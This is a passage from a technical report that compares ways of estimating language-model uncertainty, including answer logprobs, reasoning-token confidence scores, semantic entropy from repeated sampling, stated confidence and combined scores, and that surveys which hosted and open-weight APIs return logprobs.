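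On the mathematics test, accuracy rose from 63.6% for direct answers to 80.3% for the version trained to reason, but the answer's probability became almost useless for finding the remaining errors. Agreement between samples, which estimates the marginal probability, was much better at finding them. But on the expert questions, the answer's probability kept most of its original ranking quality in the version trained to reason. Agreement was unreliable on pet breeds, where it scored only 0.223.

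Welch and colleagues suspected that the answer becomes easy to predict because it already appears in the reasoning. To test this, they took 3,900 OK-VQA questions for which the reasoning contained the predicted answer, masked each mention of it, and recalculated the answer's probability. The rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is good evidence for their explanation on short factual answers, but the evidence is weaker for mathematics, where masking random tokens made the ranking much worse, perhaps because it removed steps that the solution needed.

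The same problem affects ordinary chat models when a prompt asks for an explanation first. For *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered a comparison of GPT-4o's token probabilities with its stated confidence. Their prompts asked for the reasoning before the answer, and they noticed that a phrase such as "therefore the answer should be: C" strongly biased the probability of the letter that followed. They published the comparison with a warning about this bias. A customer who wants the probability of a direct answer from such a model should therefore ask for the answer before the explanation.

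Some reasoning models keep more uncertainty in their answer probabilities than others. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of the answer letter on four multiple-choice tests. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open models, and Mistral's Magistral, nearly all the probability was on one letter. The reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 covered several options, and their probabilities remained spread out. These two models were calibrated about as well as their base models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but they could not test it because the companies have not disclosed enough about their methods.

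These results for Qwen3 seem to conflict with those of Welch and colleagues for Qwen3-VL-8B, but the two studies measured different things. Müller and colleagues tested calibration on text, while Welch and colleagues tested ranking on images, where a model can reason consistently from a misread image. Saturation is therefore common but not inevitable, and customers can't assume that a closed model does or doesn't saturate. A temperature correction can't fix saturation, because scores that are nearly the same for every answer no longer contain the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

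### Scores over the reasoning tokens

Researchers who can see the whole text can also look for uncertainty in the reasoning itself. The best-known method, DeepConf, comes from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*. At each position i, it averages the negative logprobs of the k most likely tokens:

Cᵢ = -(1/k) Σⱼ log Pᵢ(j)

A high value of C means high confidence. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the two unlikely ones have very negative logprobs and C is 3.08. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, C is 1.11. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that C measures how peaked the distribution is, rather than how likely the chosen token was.

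Fu and colleagues average C over windows of, for example, 2,048 tokens, because a single average over the whole text could hide a short breakdown in the reasoning. They score each text by its least confident window, by the mean of its least confident 10% of windows, or by its last 2,048 tokens. To answer a question, they sample many reasoning texts, keep those with the highest scores, and take a vote weighted by confidence.

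They tested five open models on four mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the competitions. The filtered vote keeps the 10% of texts with the most confident endings.

| Model and competition | One text | Majority of 512 | Filtered vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
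| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Fu and colleagues report 14 combinations of model and test for this type of vote. Filtering beat ordinary majority voting in 11 and did worse in three, and the median gain was 1.1 percentage points. HMMT has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. The 14-point gain for DeepSeek-8B is still large, but most of the other differences are about one problem or less.

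One version of the method sets a confidence threshold from 16 complete texts, then stops generating any further text as soon as its confidence falls below that threshold. This version used up to 84.7% fewer tokens than ordinary voting.

A better vote does not prove that the score detects errors in reasoning. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) sampled 16 reasoning texts from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for each of 500 mathematics problems, and compared right and wrong answers to the same problem to remove the effect of difficulty. The AUROC of the least confident window was 0.585 on competition problems (MATH500) and 0.625 on school problems (GSM8K). Ranking the texts from shortest to longest gave 0.715 and 0.636. After Mallappa removed the part of the confidence score that length could explain, its AUROC fell to 0.486 and 0.520, which is no better than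 guessing.

Length affects this score because confidence has more chances to drift down in a longer text. In competition texts of at least 6,144 tokens, the lowest window average fell by 0.74 when Mallappa extended the part examined from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which removes slow drifts but keeps the values, it fell by only 0.15.

This audit does not refute the results of Fu and colleagues. It used one small model and easier problems, and 44% of the competition texts with answers were shorter than a single window. Only 31 of the competition problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. But the audit shows that length is a necessary baseline. Without a comparison with length, a confidence score that does better than chance does not show that the model's probabilities contribute anything.

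### Variety of wording and real doubt

The log-probability of a reasoning text may reflect the variety of possible wordings more than the model's uncertainty about the answer. Suppose a model could begin a step with "So", "Thus", "Hence" or "Therefore", each with a probability of 25%. The entropy at that token is 1.39 nats, although the choice doesn't affect the answer. If the model later chooses between 12 and 18 with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the entropy is only 0.33 nats.

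The total entropy of the reasoning splits into a part that bears on the answer and a part that does not:

H(R | x) = I(A; R | x) + H(R | x, A)

The first part can't be larger than the entropy of the answer, which is at most 1.39 nats for a question with four options. The competition texts in Mallappa's experiment averaged 3,761 tokens. Even if the average entropy were only 0.1 nats per token, the total would be 376 nats, so less than 0.4% of it could concern the choice of answer. The rest would come from different wordings and different routes to the same answer.

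This makes the sum of a reasoning text's logprobs a very poor measure of doubt about the answer. It affects averages and windows less, because a hard problem might make a model less certain about many tokens at once. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) tries to reduce the influence of generic wording by averaging only the least likely 10% of tokens, but its rankings were almost the same as those based on the average logprob of the whole text (correlation 0.983).

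Words that seem to express doubt are also weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Fu and colleagues suggest that drops in confidence around words such as "wait" and "however" disrupt the reasoning and lead to errors. Mallappa found that confidence fell sharply at such words and recovered over about 50 tokens, but the fall looked the same in right and wrong answers. Wrong answers contained slightly more of these words (6.7 per thousand tokens on the competition problems, compared with 5.8 in right answers).

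*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports a similar problem for confidence scores calculated from token logprobs during the reasoning. These scores stayed above 0.8 whether or not the final answer was right, and their calibration worsened as the reasoning progressed. A score based on the distribution of possible answers did little better at the first step, with an AUROC of 0.547, so an estimate of the answer distribution does not necessarily detect errors well.

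### What customers can do with token counts and summaries

OpenAI's customers can't calculate any of these confidence scores for hidden reasoning, but they can use its length instead. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer reasoning generally went with lower accuracy on two sets of difficult science questions, in line with Mallappa's results for mathematics. Length is easy to try as a score because every response includes the number of reasoning tokens at no extra cost.

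The count depends on the settings as well as the question. OpenAI's models use more tokens at higher reasoning effort, and the "pro" mode adds further work before the answer, so counts are comparable only within the same model, mode and effort level. A high count is a reason to check an answer, but it doesn't prove an error, because a difficult question can need a long solution that the model gets right.

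It is harder to judge how much summaries help predict errors. A summary could show that the model reached two different answers and had to choose between them, which neither the token count nor the answer's logprob would show. But the summary rewords the original reasoning and may leave out its hesitation. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the model has to name the capital of France. The summary describes the answer as a well-known fact and then mostly discusses the tone of the reply.

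A customer can use a few hundred questions with known answers to test how well summaries predict whether an answer is correct. A second model can rate how much doubt each summary expresses, and the customer can compare the AUROC of these ratings with that of the token count. The second model should also rate the answers without their summaries, because it may recognise a wrong answer without seeing the summary.

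## Measuring uncertainty from text alone: repeated sampling and stated confidence

When an API returns no log-probabilities (logprobs), customers can still measure a model's uncertainty by sending the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree, or by asking the model to state its confidence. Both methods need only the generated text, so they work even when the API hides the model's reasoning. But repeated sampling multiplies the price of an answer, and most models' stated confidence is higher than their accuracy justifies.

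### Counting answers by meaning

Each call to a reasoning model produces a new reasoning text, so the share of calls that end in a given answer estimates its marginal answer probability. The customer has to group the answers by meaning before counting them, because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same answer.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned these counts into an uncertainty score called **discrete semantic entropy**. They needed it because GPT-4's API did not return logprobs at the time. If n_c of M sampled answers have the meaning c, the score is

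DSE = -Σ (n_c / M) ln(n_c / M), summed over all meanings c

Ordinary semantic entropy uses the model's probabilities for the answers in each group, while the discrete form uses the group's share of the samples.

The toy model of Australia's capital gives Canberra a probability of 0.78 and Sydney 0.22. In ten calls it might produce "It's Canberra" four times, "Canberra" three times, and "It is Canberra", "Sydney" and "It's Sydney" once each. That makes eight answers for Canberra and two for Sydney, so the score is -(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50 nats. The true semantic entropy is 0.53. A customer who counted the five wordings separately would get 1.42.

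Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge whether two answers imply each other, and its judgements agreed well with those of human raters. A new answer has to be compared with only one member of each existing group of equivalent answers, so ten answers with the same meaning take nine comparisons and ten with different meanings take 45.

Grouping can go wrong when answers differ in detail. A model asked when a broadcaster launched its digital service sometimes gave "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The grouping step treated these as having different meanings, which made the model look uncertain about a fact it gave consistently.

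### How precise ten samples are

If an answer has a true probability of p, its share among n samples has a standard error of

√(p(1 - p) / n)

If a model gives a particular answer with probability 0.8, the standard error of an estimate from 10 calls is 0.13. Getting that answer in eight of ten calls is therefore compatible with a true probability below 0.5 or above 0.9. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 64 calls.

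When all ten answers agree, the formula misleadingly gives an error of zero. If a model gives an answer other than its usual one at a rate of q, the chance of getting the usual answer in all ten calls is (1 - q)¹⁰. This is 5% when q is 26%, so after ten identical answers the rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 identical answers. The toy model would answer Canberra ten times in a row in 8% of attempts, and its discrete semantic entropy would then be zero.

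Small samples also tend to miss rare meanings, which makes the estimated entropy too low on average. The shortfall is roughly (K - 1)/(2M) nats for K possible meanings and M samples, or 0.05 nats for two meanings and ten samples.

Counting repeated samples can't practically give the probability of a long text. A 100-token answer with an average logprob of -0.3 per token has a probability of e⁻³⁰, so a customer would need about ten trillion calls to expect to see that exact wording once. An API that returns logprobs gives that probability in one call.

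### What ten calls cost

Repeated sampling is expensive with reasoning models because customers pay for hidden reasoning tokens. Suppose a current model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (round figures for illustration). A 500-token question that takes 5,000 reasoning tokens and 200 answer tokens costs 5.3 cents. Ten calls cost 53 cents, so asking 1,000 such questions ten times each costs $530, compared with $53 for asking each once. If a hard question takes 30,000 reasoning tokens, ten calls cost about $3.

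Michael and colleagues spent $234 on GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which gives a rough cost for older models. If each model answered all 7,514 of their questions once, each answer cost about 1.6 cents, and sampling every question ten times would have cost around $2,300.

Grouping the answers adds to the cost, but a small model can do it cheaply. The calls can run in parallel, so ten samples don't have to take ten times as long. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method intended to lower the cost of estimating semantic entropy. A customer could start with two or three samples and request more only if the decision depends on them.

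### When the temperature is fixed

Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 and one more at 0.1. They treated the low-temperature answer as the model's best one and checked whether it was right. A customer who can't lower the temperature can instead treat the most common meaning among the samples as the model's best answer.

A temperature fixed at 1 is otherwise no obstacle. It is the usual choice for sampling, and Michael and colleagues could run o3 only at this setting. An unknown temperature, as with Google's newest models, is a problem. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 78% and 22% at T = 1. If the service sampled at T = 0.5, the answers would appear in about 93% and 7% of calls. Ten calls would all give the more likely answer 47% of the time, compared with 8% at T = 1. The customer could not tell whether the model was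 more certain or the temperature was lower.

The counts would still show how often the service gives each answer, which may be all the customer needs. An unknown temperature also matters less for ranking questions put to one model than for comparing models. Farquhar and colleagues found that their method was not particularly sensitive to how they sampled. But a threshold tuned on one version of a model may be wrong for the next if the provider has changed the sampling.

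When the answers hardly vary, a customer can vary the question instead. Wang and Zhang tested SPUQ, a method that sends the original question and four rewordings. For GPT-5-mini, SPUQ's AUROC was 0.79 on trivia questions, 0.81 on questions that combine several facts and 0.72 on questions about a conversation. Semantic entropy from five answers to the original question scored 0.71, 0.75 and 0.69. However, a rewording may change the meaning of the question, and the answers may then differ for that reason.

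### Semantic entropy with and without log-probabilities

Semantic entropy loses almost nothing when counts replace probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two forms performed similarly, and later results agree. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports these AUROCs for Falcon-7B-Instruct, an open model:

| Questions | With logprobs | Counts only |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.791 | 0.779 |
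| Facts from Wikipedia (SQuAD) | 0.665 | 0.655 |
| Search queries (NQ) | 0.716 | 0.714 |
| School mathematics (SVAMP) | 0.698 | 0.711 |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 0.831 | 0.828 |

The largest difference is 0.013, smaller than the standard deviation of any of these scores. Counts are also better in principle for a model with hidden reasoning, because they cover many reasoning texts instead of one.

The evidence on whether semantic entropy beats simpler scores that need logprobs has changed. Farquhar and colleagues compared several scores on six open models and five sets of questions. Averaged over all 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy computed from the logprobs of whole answers without grouping them by meaning.

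In *Generating with Confidence* (2023), Lin and colleagues measured how similar each pair of sampled answers is, without assigning each answer to a single group, and computed uncertainty from the resulting network of similarities. One of their scores is essentially the average dissimilarity over all pairs. If eight of ten answers agree fully with each other and the other two agree only with each other, the score is 1 - (8² + 2²)/10² = 0.32. Lin and colleagues concluded that a simple measure of how widely the meanings spread can reliably predict the quality of answers. In Wang and Zhang's later tests with five samples, the average-dissimilarity score had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for discrete semantic entropy.

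For newer OpenAI models, scores based on logprobs look stronger. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question (20 for the cheques) from four models, including GPT-5.4. The table gives the AUROCs for GPT-5.4. The graded score uses the similarities between answers without sorting the answers into groups. The token score combines the entropy of the returned top-k lists with the variation in the model's confidence across samples. The mixed score multiplies an answer's uncertainty, calculated from its logprobs, by how much its meaning differs from that of the other samples.

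| Task | Discrete semantic entropy (text only) | Graded score (text only) | Token score (logprobs) | Mixed score (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law knowledge | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.580 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.670 |
| Summaries of financial texts | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.694 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.681 |
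| Reading comprehension | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.621 |
| Questions about regulatory filings | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 |
| Reading handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.770 |

Discrete semantic entropy did no better than chance on four of the seven tasks. The token score beat it on all seven, even though GPT-5.4 returned only one token per position, which gave the score very little information. The tests were small, with 30 questions about filings and 154 to 200 for each of the other tasks. On every task, the best-scoring method's confidence interval overlapped that of at least one other method.

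Semantic entropy did badly partly because Pawar and colleagues grouped answers with similar embeddings, rather than testing whether the answers imply each other. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and two answers that differ only in a date or an amount can have very similar ones. For the financial summaries, all samples fell into one group in 99% of the cases where the model was wrong. The graded score reached 0.750 using the same similarities, so the grouping discarded useful information in the samples.

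Better grouping would not help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Discrete semantic entropy is then zero, just as it is when the model is always right. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method only for "confabulations", errors that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and not for false facts learned from training data. Logprobs only sometimes distinguish consistent wrong answers from consistent right ones. Among questions where all samples formed one group, Pawar and colleagues found that 21% to 56% of wrong answers, depending on the task, had a lower token score than the median right answer.

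Across ten models, Villani and colleagues found that their Calibrated Entropy Score, which needs only one answer, was statistically indistinguishable from methods that need several. This may be because newer models repeat themselves more than the ones Farquhar and colleagues tested, so fewer of their errors show up as disagreement between answers. But this explanation is uncertain because the two studies also used different questions and grouping methods.

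The ranking may also depend on the type of input. For audio models, *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) finds that both forms of semantic entropy generally beat token-based entropy. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that token scores have the best AUROCs. It also reports that semantic entropy takes six times as much compute as a single answer when it uses five samples, and 11 times as much when it uses ten.

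### Asking a model for its confidence

A stated confidence is much cheaper than repeated sampling, since the model can write it in the same reply as the answer. Michael and colleagues told models to reason briefly, answer, and then give a probability between 0 and 1 that was "an honest reflection" of how likely the answer was to be correct. For multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for every option, and the researchers rescaled the probabilities if they did not add up to 1.

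Wang and Zhang compared four kinds of prompt on GPT-5-mini and three open models. The table shows averages over three sets of questions with free-form answers. For the last two columns, they sampled five replies, grouped the answers by meaning and averaged the confidence within each group.

| What the model writes | AUROC, one reply | ECE, one reply | AUROC, five replies | ECE, five replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
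| Reasoning, an answer and one number | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Two candidate answers, each with a number | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Several candidates and "None of the above", with numbers that add up to 1 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| An answer with a phrase such as "I am not very sure" | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

The third prompt was best on every measure. A likely reason, given in *Probability is Not Enough* (2026), is that a model asked for a single number can focus on the answer it already prefers, while one that has to list alternatives must share the probability among them. Phrases such as "not very sure" did worst, since someone has to decide what number each one stands for.

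For GPT-5-mini, the confidence stated in a single reply to this third prompt had an AUROC of 0.83, 0.82 and 0.80 on the three sets. The 0.80 is uncertain because GPT-5-mini got only about 28 of the 500 questions in that set wrong. Semantic entropy from five samples scored 0.69 to 0.75. Even so, this is good evidence that a customer should try asking the model for its confidence before paying for repeated samples.

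### The first comparisons with log-probabilities

Early work on stated confidence had mixed results. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, all trained with human feedback. The models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than answer probabilities estimated from ten samples, often with about half the calibration error. These models' APIs did not return logprobs, so the result compares two text-only methods.

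Xiong, Hu and colleagues compared text-only methods with methods that use token probabilities in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024). They reported AUROCs of 0.522 without probabilities and 0.605 with them, and called the gap narrow, although 0.522 is barely better than guessing. They also found that models were usually overconfident, but larger and more capable models did better.

Those numbers are out of date. For example, in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions, from school mathematics to law. A single stated confidence had average AUROCs of about 0.7, though the AUROC for law was 0.574.

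### Overconfidence and round numbers

Newer models are still overconfident on average. The 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. To test this, the researchers asked the models to predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the probability that the prediction was within a given number of years. The researchers calculated the correct probability from official life tables. When the prediction had to be within one year, the models stated 34% on average and the true figure was 10%. Within 20 years, they stated 81% and the true figure was 92%.

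Stated confidence is also a poor guide to which of two models to trust. On logic questions from a law school admission test, GPT-4o had a stated confidence of 86% but an accuracy of 36%, while the reasoning model o3 had a stated confidence of 82% and an accuracy of 97%.

Models tend to state their confidence in round numbers. In the life expectancy test, 91% of the confidence values from chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models. Token probabilities fell on such multiples less than 1% of the time. Because of this rounding, many answers receive the same stated confidence, so a customer can't rank them.

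Stated probabilities tracked true probabilities much better in the reasoning models (correlation 0.94) than in the chat models (0.48). Part of this difference may come from memory rather than judgement, since at least half of the answers from o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained strong evidence of knowledge of the life tables.

More reasoning may help as well, up to a point. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 closed models on 200 private multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and random guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort.

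Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, while five models scored worse than 0.1875. Some of those five may still be well calibrated, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy and on how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, a perfectly calibrated model that always states 70% confidence scores 0.21. But a calibrated model's expected score is at most 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 shows poor calibration.

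The models' stated confidence was too low on questions about facts they could not have learned, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. It was usually 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing, but their answers were correct more often than that.

Two later models show how much providers differ. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, so those numbers do little to rank the answers. Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale and was close to calibrated in the test's "clean" condition, but mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

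A model's stated confidence is text it has learned to produce, and it may not reflect what the network has computed about the answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of open models contains well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but that this information is almost unrelated to the confidence the models state. Using it to adjust the stated confidence reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. Customers of closed models can't do this because it requires access to the network's internals.

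### Sensitivity to wording

The phrasing of the request affects the results, but more elaborate instructions don't reliably improve them. Del and colleagues compared three ways of asking for a confidence along with the answer. On mathematics, a plain request gave an AUROC of 0.732, asking the model to check its reasoning first gave 0.708, and asking it to reflect on its certainty gave 0.694. On humanities questions the order was reversed, but the three scores were within 0.014 of each other. Having the model read and rate its own reasoning in a separate call was no better overall, and customers of closed models can't use that method because they can't see the full reasoning.

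The prompt affects calibration more than ranking. In Wang and Zhang's tests, the calibration error from one reply ranged from 0.14 to 0.25, depending on the prompt. A customer should therefore keep the wording fixed and test it on questions with known answers. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right 80% of the time, the customer can read 95% as 80%. This correction holds only for questions of similar difficulty, because overconfidence grows as questions get harder.

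Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities on GPT-4o and two open Llama models. The two methods had similar calibration errors, with stated confidence slightly better in most cases. The comparison is not a fair test of token probabilities, because the models reasoned before answering.

### Combining the two methods

Agreement between samples and stated confidence work better together than either does alone. Del and colleagues took the average of the two:

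score = ½ × (share of samples with the most common answer) + ½ × (average confidence stated for that answer)

If two samples agree, with stated confidences of 90% and 80%, the score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.85 = 0.925. If they disagree and the chosen answer has a stated confidence of 90%, the score is 0.70. These scores are useful for ranking answers, but they are not probabilities. The table gives average AUROCs for the three open reasoning models.

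| Subject | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Two samples with the combined score beat eight samples with either method alone. Two samples either agree or disagree, so agreement alone leaves most questions tied, and the stated confidence breaks those ties. The weights given to agreement and stated confidence hardly matter, as long as the score includes both. The gain in mathematics is partly due to a set of only 60 competition problems, where the AUROC rose by 0.23 from a single stated confidence to the combined score with two samples. On the two larger mathematics sets, it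 rose by 0.07 and 0.09.

Combinations also did well in Wang and Zhang's comparison of 24 methods. SteerConf had the highest average AUROC, at 0.826. It repeats the question with prompts that push the model towards caution or confidence, and lowers the score if the answer or the stated confidence changes. Taking five samples with the "None of the above" prompt scored 0.825 and was much better calibrated.

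Averaging over samples can make calibration worse on easy questions. On the conversation questions, GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time, and its calibration error was 0.01 with a single stated confidence but 0.11 with five samples. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few inconsistent replies lowered the confidence in answers that were nearly always right.

If an API returns logprobs, a customer can combine them with repeated samples. Pawar and colleagues trained a classifier on both, and it gave the best result in nearly half of their comparisons, but it needs labelled answers for training. The mixed score in their table needs labelled answers only for choosing a threshold, and it was the best method for ambiguous questions on all four models.

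### Which tasks still need log-probabilities

Text-only methods work better for questions that need long reasoning. On the mathematics test of Welch and colleagues, agreement between samples ranked answers well, while the logprob of the final answer was almost useless. For short factual answers, the two kinds of score often perform similarly, and which is better depends on the model. Logprobs have a clearer advantage in tasks such as reading comprehension, where a model tends to give the same answer each time, whether or not it is right.

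Repeated sampling is impractical for measuring small probabilities. Suppose a customer wants to flag every message that the model gives more than a 1% chance of being a threat. To rule out a higher probability at 95% confidence, the customer would need 299 calls per message without a single "threat". A top-k list might show the probability in one call. The customer could also ask the model to state a probability, but would have to check against labelled messages whether "1%" means anything different from "5%".

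Neither text-only method can replace logprobs for scoring a text that the customer supplies. Repeated sampling would almost never reproduce the text, and a model can't report each token's probability when asked.

Measuring uncertainty in long answers takes many model calls. Two biographies of the same person can mention different facts without contradicting each other, so comparing whole texts would exaggerate the uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The discrete semantic entropy of these answers and the original claim, averaged over the questions, detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true. A biography with seven claims and two questions per claim would need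 42 extra answers, plus calls to split the text, write the questions and group the answers.

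## Open-weight models: full access, unstable numbers and use as surrogates

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it and read the probability of every token. Most customers instead rent such models from hosting companies, which return only some of the log-probabilities (logprobs) or none. These logprobs can also differ between identical requests and between hosts. Researchers have also used open models as surrogates for closed ones, substituting their logprobs for those the closed model's API does not return.

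### What hosted services return

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that 23% of the reachable models on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 API providers, returned between 5 and 20 logprobs per token. These included open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, also sells access to its own models. According to DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, customers can request logprobs for up to 20 tokens per position, and the placeholder -9999.0 marks tokens outside the top 20, as it does at OpenAI. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek returns the full reasoning text with a separate list of its logprobs, so customers can calculate confidence scores for the reasoning. This access may be fairly new, since requests for logprobs from the older deepseek-reasoner model caused an error, according to documentation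 from New API, a third party.

Moonshot AI's Kimi models also offer lists of up to 20 tokens. Kimi's *Chat Completions API* describes the settings for K3 and two older models, and Moonshot offers the same settings for its flagship, K3.1 Pro. A July 2026 copy of Kimi's documentation on a test site lacks the settings, which suggests that Moonshot added them later. K3.1 Pro always reasons before answering and returns its reasoning text, but Moonshot does not specify whether the logprobs cover that text. A customer can find out by counting the logprobs. In one of Kimi's example responses, 90 of the 112 output tokens are reasoning, so 112 logprobs would cover everything and about 22 would cover only the answer.

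Mistral's API reference page, *Chat*, lists no setting for logprobs. The company's open models returned them through other hosts on OpenRouter, so access depends on the host as well as the model.

Together AI and Fireworks host models from many developers, and both let customers score their own text by combining the "echo" setting with logprobs, as OpenAI did until 2023. Fireworks' *Create Completion* adds a setting that returns only the last tokens of the prompt, which is enough to compare several possible answers to a long question. By default, Fireworks lists at most five tokens per position with their logprobs, but the limit can differ between deployments. It always returns the logprob of the token the model produced, even if that token is not on the list.

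| Service | Longest top-k list | Scoring of supplied text | Logprobs for reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 20 | No setting in the chat service | Yes, in a separate list |
| Kimi | 20 | No setting | Not specified |
| Mistral | None | No setting | None |
| Together AI | 20 | Yes | Not specified |
| Fireworks | 5 by default | Yes | Probably, with the raw output |
| Own hardware | Whole vocabulary | Yes | Yes |

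The entry for Fireworks is an inference. Fireworks can return the model's raw output with logprobs, and the raw output of a reasoning model normally includes its reasoning.

DeepSeek and Kimi offer a slow way to score a short text, because both let a customer write the beginning of the model's answer. To find the logprob of "whitepaper", the customer requests an answer and reads the logprob of "white" from the list, then sends a second request in which the answer already starts with "white" and reads the logprob of "paper". The sum of the two logprobs is the logprob of the whole word. This takes one request per token and fails if any token is outside the top 20.

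DeepSeek also accepts the beginning of a reasoning text in a test version of its service. In principle, a customer could use this to repeat the experiment of Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, who cut reasoning texts off partway and sampled new continuations.

Some APIs for open-weight models also limit temperature control. DeepSeek ignores the temperature setting when its models reason, and Kimi's documentation lists no temperature setting for K3.1 Pro. Together AI and Fireworks accept custom temperatures.

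### Running the weights oneself

A user who runs an open-weight model can read every logit, choose the temperature, score any text and use methods that need the network's hidden states. The model also stays the same until the user changes it, so other researchers can repeat the measurement years later.

The main obstacle is size. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes before it processes any text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) write in *Model Equality Testing* that most users therefore have to rent this model. Quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, reduces the size to about 200 gigabytes at four bits. But it also changes the probabilities, so the user is measuring the uncertainty of a slightly different model.

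Full distributions also take up a lot of storage. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so one distribution takes up about half a megabyte at four bytes per number, and the distributions for a 1,000-token answer take up about 513 megabytes. A user who needs only the token entropy can calculate it at each step and save one number instead of 128,256.

### Why identical requests return different numbers

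Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Computing each logit takes an enormous number of such additions.

To save time, a server processes requests from several customers together as a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the software divides up the additions, and therefore their order. Chauvin and colleagues explain that most of this software gives the same result for the same batch, but a customer has no control over the other requests in it. Providers also send successive requests to different processors, which adds variation.

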